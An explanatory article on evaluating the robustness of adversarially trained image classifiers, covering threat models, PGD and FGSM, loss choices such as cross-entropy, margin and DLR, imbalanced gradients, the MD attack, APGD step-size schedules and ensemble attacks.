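# Ensemble and single white-box attacks in measuring the robustness of adversarially trained image models

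## How robustness to small image changes is measured

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". With most classifiers, someone who knows the network can shift every pixel by an amount too small to notice to make the network choose a wrong class, often with high confidence. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that one network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered with a very simple method.

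A classifier is robust to the extent that it still classifies images correctly after small changes to them. Evaluators cannot try every possible change to every image, so they use a search procedure, called an attack, to look for changes that cause errors, and count the images for which it finds none. The result depends on the attack as well as the classifier. A single attack can miss adversarial examples that a combination of different attacks would find, even on adversarially trained classifiers.

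### Scores, probabilities and the perturbation budget

To the network, a picture is a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. A colour picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d$ is 3,072. From these numbers the network computes one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

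$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For example, logits of 1 and 0 for two classes give probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's answer doesn't change.

Before anyone can attack the network, someone has to say what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call this the threat model and split it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the usual threat model for images any wrong class counts as a success, the attacker knows the whole network, and no pixel value may move by more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. For an original picture $x$ the allowed region is

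$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{\, x' \in [0,1]^d : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

If the network classifies $x$ correctly as $y$, then an adversarial example is any $x'$ in this region whose highest logit belongs to a class other than $y$. (Usage varies a little. Some authors, as Carlini and colleagues note, count any change of answer, whether or not the first answer was right.)

Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 gives the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets an attacker change a stored value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image at once, raising some and lowering others. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) follows common practice in using 8/255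 for CIFAR-10 and the related 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

The budget, which is the most an attacker may change each pixel, has to stay small, or the image's true class may change. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey square, which a classifier can only guess at. Carlini and colleagues also concede that a per-pixel limit doesn't reflect real attacks well. They defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a more realistic one.

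### How a gradient attack searches

Whether the network errs is a yes-or-no matter, and a yes-or-no quantity gives no hint about which way to push a pixel. An attack therefore works on a substitute, a loss $L$ that varies gradually with the picture and tends to rise as the network gets closer to a mistake. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the attacker's task as a constrained maximisation:

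$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(z(x'), y)$$

The usual choice for $L$ is cross-entropy, a loss that ordinary training tries to make small:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Cross-entropy is zero when the right class has probability 1 and grows as that probability falls. A model can still classify an image correctly when the cross-entropy is high.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, climbs this loss in small steps. The name is slightly off, since the attacker is going uphill; it comes from descending the negative of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start from a random point in the allowed region and repeat

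$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed region to the nearest allowed value.

In an invented example, a picture has two pixels with stored values $a = 100$ and $b = 150$, and a toy classifier has logits $z_{\text{cat}} = 0.06b - 8$ and $z_{\text{dog}} = 0.10a - 10$. The classifier correctly predicts "cat". The budget is 8, so $a$ may range from 92 to 108 and $b$ from 142 to 158. The random start is (107, 149), and the step size is 2.

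At that point the gradient of the cross-entropy is about (0.044, −0.026), so brightening the first pixel or darkening the second raises the loss. The signs are (+1, −1), and a step of 2 leads to (109, 147). But 109 is over the limit, so the projection brings it back to 108. At (108, 147), "cat" is still slightly ahead. A second step leads to (110, 145), which the projection changes to (108, 145), and the model's answer changes to "dog".

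| Point | $a$ | $b$ | Cat logit | Dog logit | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Random start | 107 | 149 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| After step 1 | 108 | 147 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.505 | 0.683 |
| After step 2 | 108 | 145 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.475 | 0.744 |

The attack can ignore the size of the gradient because the limit on changes applies to each pixel separately. Changing one pixel less would not let the attacker change another pixel more.

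The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simple method that Goodfellow and colleagues used, is the one-step case of PGD. It starts at the original picture and changes each pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$ in a single step, $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. In the toy case this gives (108, 142), the most damaging point in the region, because the logits are linear functions of the pixels and the best direction is the same everywhere. In a deep network the best direction can change as the picture changes, so PGD recomputes the gradient at each step.

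Small changes add up to more across a full image than across two pixels. If a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values and the weights have average size $m$, the best attack shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 values, a budget $\epsilon$ of 8/255 and an average weight of 0.01 (a made-up figure), the shift is about 0.96, roughly equal to the lead "cat" had at the start of the toy example.

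### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Mądry and colleagues ask instead for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

The trainer carries out the inner maximisation by running PGD, the attack, against the current network. The altered pictures replace the original training pictures, and the trainer carries out the outer minimisation by adjusting the weights to lower the loss on them. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this procedure for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues rely on the observation that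 the worst-case loss keeps falling during training.

Adversarial training with a weak attack produces a model with weak robustness. Networks trained with FGSM at a large perturbation budget learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces, but had no robustness to PGD.

Madry et al. trained a CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, though isolated higher peaks might exist. If the same were true of classification errors, there would be little reason to run a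 second gradient attack.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly both before and after a given attack alters them. The figures of 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8% are robust accuracies of the same network under different attacks, and only 45.8% can be close to the network's true robustness.

An adversarial example proves that the network is not robust on that picture, since anyone can feed it to the network and check the error. A search can fail even when such an example exists. An evaluator who stopped the toy attack after step 1 would have counted the picture as robust, although an adversarial example was two grey levels away. The true robust accuracy on a set of pictures is therefore at most the accuracy measured under an attack.

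Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this in terms of loss. They write $L(\theta)$ for the average of the true worst-case losses and $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$ for the average loss that a particular attack $f$ achieves, and they name the difference obscurity:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

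An attack can overestimate a network's robustness but never underestimate it, because no attack can raise the loss above its maximum over the allowed image changes. Adding images to the test set averages out ordinary sampling errors, which go in both directions, but it does not reduce the error from a weak attack. A high score may therefore mean that the network has few adversarial examples, or only that the attack $f$ has trouble finding them. One possible cause of the second case is gradient masking, where the gradients become useless to an attacker but the adversarial examples remain.

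Random trials are a poor replacement for a search for adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a mathematical proof rules out every adversarial example within the allowed amount of change, gives a lower bound. For one digit classifier in Croce and Hein's evaluation, the two bounds are close, at 93.32% certified and 93.96% under attack.

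Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows about the network. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes the common distinction between white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, as FGSM and PGD do, and black-box attacks, which use only its output. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner objected in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that researchers had applied these labels to several slightly different threat models.

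White-box attacks are the natural choice for measuring robustness, because an attacker with full access to the network can do whatever a less informed attacker can. Robustness to the best white-box attack therefore implies robustness to black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 64.2% to 86.0% when they attacked it with adversarial examples made on other networks. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, Carlini and colleagues treat it as a warning that the network is masking its gradients and that the white-box attack needs fixing.

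It makes no sense to cap the attacker's computing time to get a better robustness score. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a network that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Several attacks and the gap between them

Since every attack gives an upper bound, an evaluator can run several and keep the best result for each picture. This is an ensemble attack: a picture counts as broken if any member breaks it. Write $s_a(x) = 1$ if the network still classifies $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Attack $a$ alone gives a robust accuracy equal to the mean of $s_a(x)$ over the test pictures, and the ensemble gives

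$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x} \ \min_{a} \ s_a(x)$$

which can never exceed the lowest figure that any member reaches alone. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, follows this rule. So do restarts of a single attack: Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, runs PGD from three random starting points and keeps the worst outcome for each picture, though that remains one attack, repeated.

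An ensemble attack runs several search procedures against one network. In the same literature, "ensemble" can also mean a group of networks, as when an attacker without access to the target crafts one image that fools several other networks, in the hope that it will also fool the target.

The benefit of the extra attacks in an ensemble has to be measured. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring image by image, but they say the strongest single attack often comes very close to the combined result.

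The robustness gap between two attacks is the difference, in percentage points, between the robust accuracies they give for the same network and pictures. Xie and colleagues use the term for the difference between individual and ensemble attacks. Suppose a network classifies 850 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. Attack A breaks 350 of these, leaving a robust accuracy of 50.0%, and attack B breaks 370, leaving 48.0%, so the gap is two points. If B fails on 20 of the pictures that A breaks, the two attacks together break 390 and leave 46.0%, which is four points below A's figure and two below B's. An evaluator who dropped A because B is stronger would report 48.0% for a network whose robust accuracy is at most 46.0%.

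## Why the loss an attack climbs can lead it away from an error

PGD searches for high loss as a substitute for searching directly for an error. The network can still classify a high-loss image correctly, and in that case a better search for high loss brings the attack no closer to an error.

### A high loss on a correctly classified picture

*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a ten-class classifier. Two attacks altered the same picture, whose correct class is 4, within a budget of 8/255. The network still classified the picture correctly after the attack that reached a cross-entropy of 1.196, but mistook it for class 6 after the one that reached only 1.057.

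| | Failed attempt | Successful attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct class (4) | 1.438 | 2.864 |
| Logit of the strongest wrong class (6) | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| Third-highest logit | 0.314 | −0.371 |
| Probability of the correct class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Logit margin | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| DLR | −0.358 | 0.135 |
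| Probability margin | −0.100 | 0.227 |

The last three rows are calculated from the rows above them, and they rank the two attempts in the opposite order from cross-entropy. The logit margin is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, so for the failed attempt it is 1.036 − 1.438 = −0.402. The difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides this margin by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, which gives −0.402 / (1.438 − 0.314) = −0.358. The probability margin is calculated like the logit margin, but with probabilities. All three are positive when the network is wrong and negative when it is right.

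Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. The failed attempt pushed that probability lower than the successful one did, but it spread the lost probability over many other classes. The eight classes other than 4 and 6 together have 49.5% of the probability in the failed attempt and 7.8% in the successful one.

If the correct class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can have a higher one, so the network is right whenever the cross-entropy loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the probability is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher one, so the network is wrong whenever the loss is above $\log K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes. Both attempts have losses between these bounds, where the network can be right or wrong. The upper bound rises to 4.61 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and to 6.91 for 1,000 classes. With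 two classes the bounds are equal, so the cat-and-dog example did not have this ambiguity.

Even an attack that finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy within the allowed region can miss an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a small classifier that is correct at that maximum, although maximising the margin over the same region leads to an error.

To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained six CIFAR-10 networks and examined the images on which PGD failed but another attack succeeded. On one network, a ResNet-18, there were 190 such images when the other attack was Carlini-Wagner, which uses a margin loss, 213 when it was FAB, and 173 when it was Jitter. On the 190 images, PGD's failed attempts had a cross-entropy 0.105 higher on average than the Carlini-Wagner attack's successful ones. Since this is an average,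 some of the 190 may be ordinary failures in which PGD didn't reach a high loss. Liu and colleagues put the rate of "high-loss non-adversarial examples" at 1.5% to 3%.

Lowering the probability of the correct class and raising that of its strongest rival are related aims, but how closely related depends on the picture. Liu and colleagues derive the cosine of the angle between the two directions in the space of class probabilities, which is 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. With the probabilities from the worked example, their formula gives 0.51 for the failed attempt and 0.98 for the successful one. When almost all the probability is on two classes, lowering one is nearly the same as raising the other.

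### Where the cross-entropy gradient points, and why it can vanish

The gradient shows how the spreading comes about. Cross-entropy is $-z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and differentiating the logarithm gives each logit's gradient a weight equal to that class's probability:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j \nabla_x z_j = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

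The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. Each bracket is the direction that raises one wrong class relative to the correct one, and $p_i$ is its weight. In the failed attempt, class 6 has 29% of the total weight (0.2024 of 0.6975), and the other 71% goes to directions that favour classes further behind. In the successful attempt, class 6 has 88% of the weight.

The weights in this sum add up to $1 - p_y$. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the whole gradient is close to zero. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so this would not matter with exact arithmetic. But these networks usually run in single precision, a number format that rounds anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero. If every wrong logit is 110 below the correct one, each wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, so the computed gradient is zero everywhere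 and PGD does not change the image.

Rounding affects the gradient much earlier. Once the correct class's logit leads by about 17, single precision stores $p_y$ as exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower that logit becomes zero.

A network can get into this state without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes no decision, since the highest logit remains the highest, but it drives $p_y$ towards 1. Croce and Hein showed the reverse effect on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, then divided the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the attack again. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had hardly any effect. Dividing the logits made the same attack far more successful without changing the classifier's decisions.

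The results on the full test set fit this explanation, since changing the step size makes no difference when the gradient is zero. The Atzmon network classifies 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly. Six versions of PGD with cross-entropy, which differed in step size and in whether each step carried over part of the previous one, all lowered its accuracy to exactly 78.94%. With a margin loss instead, the best of the six versions lowered its accuracy to 40.21%.

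Cross-entropy can fail even when the attacker has no effective limit. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), an attack with cross-entropy could not bring one network to 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the picture with any other. Extensive tuning did not help, and the researchers changed to a margin loss. (They call it "modified DLR", but their formula has no denominator and is the plain logit margin.)

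An alternative is to keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, build on an earlier loss called MIFPE, which divides all logits by the gap between the two highest before computing the cross-entropy and treats that gap as a constant when taking the gradient. The top two logits then always differ by 1, however the network scales its outputs. Yu and colleagues replace the 1 with a value $t$ chosen to keep the worst-case rounding error small relative to the gradient. With only two classes, this amounts to maximizing $t/(1+e^t)$. The maximum is at about 1.28, where the expression is less than 4% larger than at MIFPE's value of 1.

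Rescaling the logits to prevent vanishing gradients also brings cross-entropy closer to a margin loss. In the worked example, dividing the logits of the failed attempt by their gap of 0.402 raises the share of the gradient's weight on class 6 from 29% to 63%, because larger differences between logits concentrate the probability on the classes with the highest logits. Yu and colleagues still see a reason to prefer rescaled cross-entropy to a true margin loss, since margin losses ignore most of the logits, which may weaken the attack. They report that their loss beat cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on the digit set MNIST and on both CIFAR datasets.

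### The margin loss and DLR

The logit margin as a loss goes back to Carlini and Wagner, and many papers call it the CW loss:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin's largest value in the allowed region is positive if an adversarial example exists there, so maximising the margin exactly would always find one. In principle, this removes the problem in the worked example. Adding the same constant to all logits doesn't change the margin. Multiplying the logits by a positive constant multiplies the margin and its gradient by that constant, which ordinarily doesn't affect the gradient signs that PGD follows. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradients.

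They designed DLR to remove the dependence on scale altogether:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third-highest. A constant added to every logit cancels in both differences, and a positive factor multiplying every logit cancels in the division. When the network classifies the input correctly, DLR lies between −1 and 0.

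The denominator also changes the attack's direction. At the failed attempt in the worked example, raising the strongest wrong logit by a small amount increases DLR by 0.89 times that amount. Lowering the correct logit increases DLR by only 0.57 times the change, and lowering the third-largest logit increases it by 0.32 times. The plain margin gives equal weight to the correct logit and the strongest wrong one, and no weight to the third.

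DLR can fail to guide an attack too. If the second- and third-highest logits are equal, DLR is −1 however far the correct logit is above them, so lowering the correct logit does not change the loss. DLR also needs at least three classes.

To push the network towards one chosen wrong class $t$, the attacker can replace the strongest wrong logit with $z_t$. The old denominator would then cause trouble. If $t$ happens to be the third-highest class, numerator and denominator have the same size and opposite signs, so the loss is stuck at −1. Croce and Hein avoid this by averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits:

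$$\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

With the old denominator, targeting the third-highest class in the failed attempt would always give a loss of −1. The new denominator gives about −0.98, and this value changes as the attack progresses. The targeted loss is still invariant to shifts and scaling.

Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy, the margin loss and untargeted DLR on 43 networks from published defences. With APGD, their version of PGD that sets its own step size, the average robust accuracy was 54.00% under cross-entropy, 49.46% under the margin loss and 48.53% under DLR. DLR was the strongest on average by less than one point, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger.

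Six of the networks show how much the ranking depends on the model. They come from Mądry, Alayrac, Rice, Pang and Atzmon, each with colleagues, and from Wang and Zhang. Each figure is the lowest robust accuracy, in percent, across the six PGD versions with that loss.

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Cross-entropy | Margin (CW) | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.81 | 45.77 | 46.30 |
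| Alayrac | 86.46 | 60.58 | 61.61 | 63.00 |
| Rice | 85.34 | 56.78 | 55.19 | 55.85 |
| Pang | 80.89 | 56.01 | 44.36 | 44.87 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 61.03 | 56.71 | 35.15 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 78.94 | 40.21 | 44.45 |

Cross-entropy is the strongest of the three losses on the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with plain PGD, but the weakest by more than 11 points on the Pang network. Choosing DLR for its average would overstate the Atzmon network's robustness by at least four points, and choosing the margin loss would overstate the Wang and Zhang network's by more than 21.

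No choice of loss helps a gradient-based attack if the gradients carry no useful information. A network by Xiao and colleagues computes a discontinuous function, so its output can jump when a pixel changes slightly. A gradient-based attack with the targeted DLR loss reduced its robust accuracy to 32.34%, while a random search that uses no gradients reduced it to 20.44%.

### Imbalanced gradients

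The margin is the strongest wrong logit minus the correct logit, $z_{\max} - z_y$. An attack that climbs the margin follows the sum of the gradients of $z_{\max}$ and $-z_y$. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Imbalanced Gradients* that one gradient can outweigh the other so heavily that the attack gets stuck before it finds an error.

They illustrate this with an input $x$ that is a single number, which starts at 0 and which the attacker may move anywhere between −2 and 2. The classifier correctly chooses class 1 at the start. Moving right lowers the logit of class 1 steeply, so the margin at first shifts in the attacker's favor, and the attack continues to +2, where class 1 is still ahead. The error lies to the left, where the logit of class 2 rises. The gradient of that logit alone points left, but at the starting point the steeper gradient of the class 1 logit outweighs it. The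 attack goes the wrong way because the gradient describes only how the margin changes close to the starting point.

A picture has thousands of pixel values, and the two terms can conflict on some of them and agree on others. Ma and colleagues therefore measure the imbalance over the values on which the two gradients have opposite signs. They write $r_1$ for the total size of the margin's gradient over the values where $z_{\max}$ has the larger gradient, and $r_2$ for the total over those where $-z_y$ does. The gradient imbalance ratio is

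$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

and equals 1 when neither term dominates. Several defences had a much higher ratio than either an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training.

A direct test is to drop one term from the margin and attack $z_{\max}$ alone. This should weaken the attack, and it did on the network with standard adversarial training. On four defences with a high ratio (Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Bilateral and Sense), attacking $z_{\max}$ alone succeeded on more pictures than attacking the full margin. Ma and colleagues also plotted the margin around one picture for the Adv-Interp network. The margin stayed flat in the direction that lowers the correct logit and rose sharply in the opposite direction. An attack on that picture could succeed by *raising* the logit of the correct class, because the logit of a wrong class rose faster.

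Their Margin Decomposition attack, or MD, makes use of this. It runs PGD several times from random starting points, with 100 steps in each run, and changes the loss on a fixed schedule:

$$\ell = \begin{cases} z_{\max} & \text{for the first 20 steps of even-numbered runs} \\ -z_y & \text{for the first 20 steps of odd-numbered runs} \\ z_{\max} - z_y & \text{for the remaining 80 steps} \end{cases}$$

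Half of the runs begin by following the term that doesn't dominate, whichever one that is. The last 80 steps climb the full margin, whose sign determines whether the network errs. In each stage, the step size starts at $2\epsilon$, large enough to move a pixel across its whole allowed range, and gradually shrinks to zero.

Ma and colleagues tested MD on 17 CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone some form of adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. They compared it with four other untargeted attacks: PGD with cross-entropy, PGD with the margin loss, APGD with DLR, and ODI, which randomises the logits in its first steps. MD gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 17. Its advantage over the best of the other four ranged from 0.54 to 6.41 points and exceeded two points on six networks.

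| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Cross-entropy | Margin (CW) | DLR | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.25 | 45.32 | 51.49 | 51.22 | 44.70 |
| Adv-Interp | 90.25 | 73.05 | 73.12 | 52.87 | 45.07 |
| FeaScatter | 89.98 | 69.35 | 69.56 | 51.82 | 42.16 |
| Bilateral | 90.73 | 61.20 | 61.50 | 46.36 | 39.39 |
| Sense | 91.51 | 60.61 | 60.68 | 50.54 | 39.91 |

Under PGD with cross-entropy, Adv-Interp appears almost 28 points more robust than standard adversarial training. Under MD the difference is 0.37 points, and the other three methods score below standard training. The plain margin loss does no better than cross-entropy on these four networks, even though its sign matches whether the network classifies the image correctly. DLR does much better, probably because its denominator gives less weight to lowering the correct logit, the dominant term here, though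 Ma and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Three of the four methods use label smoothing, a training technique in which the target for an image is mostly the correct class but includes a little of every other class. Ma and colleagues suspected that it caused the imbalance, because it trains the network to treat all wrong classes alike and so flattens the gradients of their logits. They trained otherwise identical networks with and without it. A researcher who relied on PGD would have reported label smoothing as a successful defence. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised robust accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but lowered it under MD from 44.70% to 44.54%. On a network with no adversarial training, label smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under MD stayed at 0%.

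The four defences showed none of the usual warning signs of gradient masking. PGD with many steps was stronger than the one-step FGSM, and with an unlimited perturbation budget it caused an error on every picture. Adversarial examples made on other networks caused fewer errors than PGD. Ma and colleagues also took 1,000 pictures on which PGD had failed, tried 100,000 random points around each, and found no errors.

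Repeating PGD did not help much either. With 400 steps and 100 random restarts, it still left Adv-Interp with 70.70% accuracy on 1,000 test pictures, compared with 45.07% for MD on the full test set. Changing the loss helped even SPSA, which has no access to the true gradient and estimates it from the network's outputs on many slightly altered pictures. Its success rate on Adv-Interp rose from 24.8% to 40.3% when it used MD's sequence of losses.

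There are reasons to discount MD's lead a little. Ma and colleagues chose the 20-step first stage by trying different lengths on the four defences where MD gains the most, so the figures for those networks may include some benefit from tuning. The comparison also leaves out attacks that try each wrong class in turn. One of these, targeted DLR, used 100 steps per class and brought Adv-Interp's accuracy down to 37.53%, well below the 45.07% under MD. When MD also tried each class in turn, the two attacks gave similar results on most networks. Targeted MD gave the lower accuracy on 12 of the 17, by at most 1.52 points, and targeted DLR did so on the other five, by at most 0.05 points.

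The imbalance ratio poorly predicts how much an evaluation has missed. The defence MART has a higher ratio than Sense, yet MD reduced MART's robust accuracy only 1.40 points further than the best competing attack did, compared with 6.41 points for Sense. The ratio describes the gradients at the unaltered image, and these can become more balanced as the attack alters the image.

### Different losses break different pictures

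MD changes its loss partway through a run, and the same idea works with other losses. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes attacks that alternate between losses during the search. They beat single-loss versions across 25 defences on three datasets. Alternating also worked better than using a weighted sum of the losses, and the paper attributes MD's success to this kind of alternation. Switching may help because one loss can still rise from a point where another has stopped rising.

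Two attacks can have nearly the same success rate on a network but succeed on different pictures. Liu and colleagues ran PGD with cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner attack for 500 steps each on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. PGD caused errors on 56.55% of the pictures and Carlini-Wagner on 56.28%. Both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the pictures, only PGD on 1.84%, and only Carlini-Wagner on 1.57%, so together they broke 58.12%. The two attacks also search in somewhat different ways, so the loss may not account for all of the difference.

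## Step sizes, starting points and target classes

Even with a suitable loss, PGD can miss an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Its step size may be too large or too small, or its starting point may lead it towards an incorrect class that no allowed perturbation can reach.

### A step size that adjusts itself

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step moves each pixel by the full step size, however close the loss is to its peak. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel and peaks 5 grey levels above the pixel's original value. Steps of 2 levels take the pixel to 2, 4 and then 6 levels above that value, after which it alternates between 4 and 6. With steps of 0.1, PGD would reach the peak, but it would need 50 iterations, and on a loss with several peaks it tends to end at the nearest one.

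Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD, or APGD, to start with long steps and shorten them when progress slows. The first step size is $2\epsilon$, the full width of a pixel's allowed range. Each update has two parts:

$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha^t \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + 0.75\,(z^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right)$$

Here $z^{t+1}$ (an image, not a logit) is the point that plain PGD would move to. APGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move, which is called momentum. Suppose a pixel has just moved from +4 to 0 relative to its original value, the budget is 8, and the gradient now points towards a brighter pixel. With a step of 16, plain PGD would stop at the limit of +8. APGD goes to 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 4 = +5.

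APGD reviews the step size at checkpoints, whose positions are fixed fractions $p_j$ of the whole run:

$$p_0 = 0, \quad p_1 = 0.22, \quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06\}$$

Each interval is shorter than the one before by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long early intervals leave time to explore the allowed region with large steps. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

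- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

At iteration 22, for example, APGD keeps the step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The condition on the highest loss detects cycles. A loss that repeatedly rises for three steps and then falls back to where it began could keep passing the 75% test without reaching a new high.

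Whenever APGD halves the step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because shorter steps cover a smaller neighbourhood. In a 100-iteration run with a budget of 8/255, the step size begins at 16 grey levels and can fall to an eighth of a level after seven halvings. A halving at iteration 99 comes too late to matter. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD with momentum on adversarially trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images and seven fixed step sizes from $2\epsilon$ to $\epsilon/100$. PGD's loss levelled off after a few iterations except at very small step sizes, which gave no better final results. APGD reached a higher loss at every budget from 25 to 1,000 iterations. With more iterations, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher, because it explored for longer. Running PGD for 1,000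 iterations therefore does not guarantee a thorough search.

Croce and Hein also ran standard PGD in their comparison of the three losses on 43 networks, with the same 100 iterations and five restarts as APGD. They tested six versions, using step sizes of $\epsilon/10$, $\epsilon/4$ and $2\epsilon$, each with and without momentum. The version with momentum and a step size of $\epsilon/4$ most often gave the lowest robust accuracy.

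| Loss | Average robust accuracy, best standard PGD version (%) | Average robust accuracy, APGD (%) | Networks on which APGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 | 32 of 43 |
| Margin (CW) | 50.42 | 49.46 | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 | 35 of 43 |

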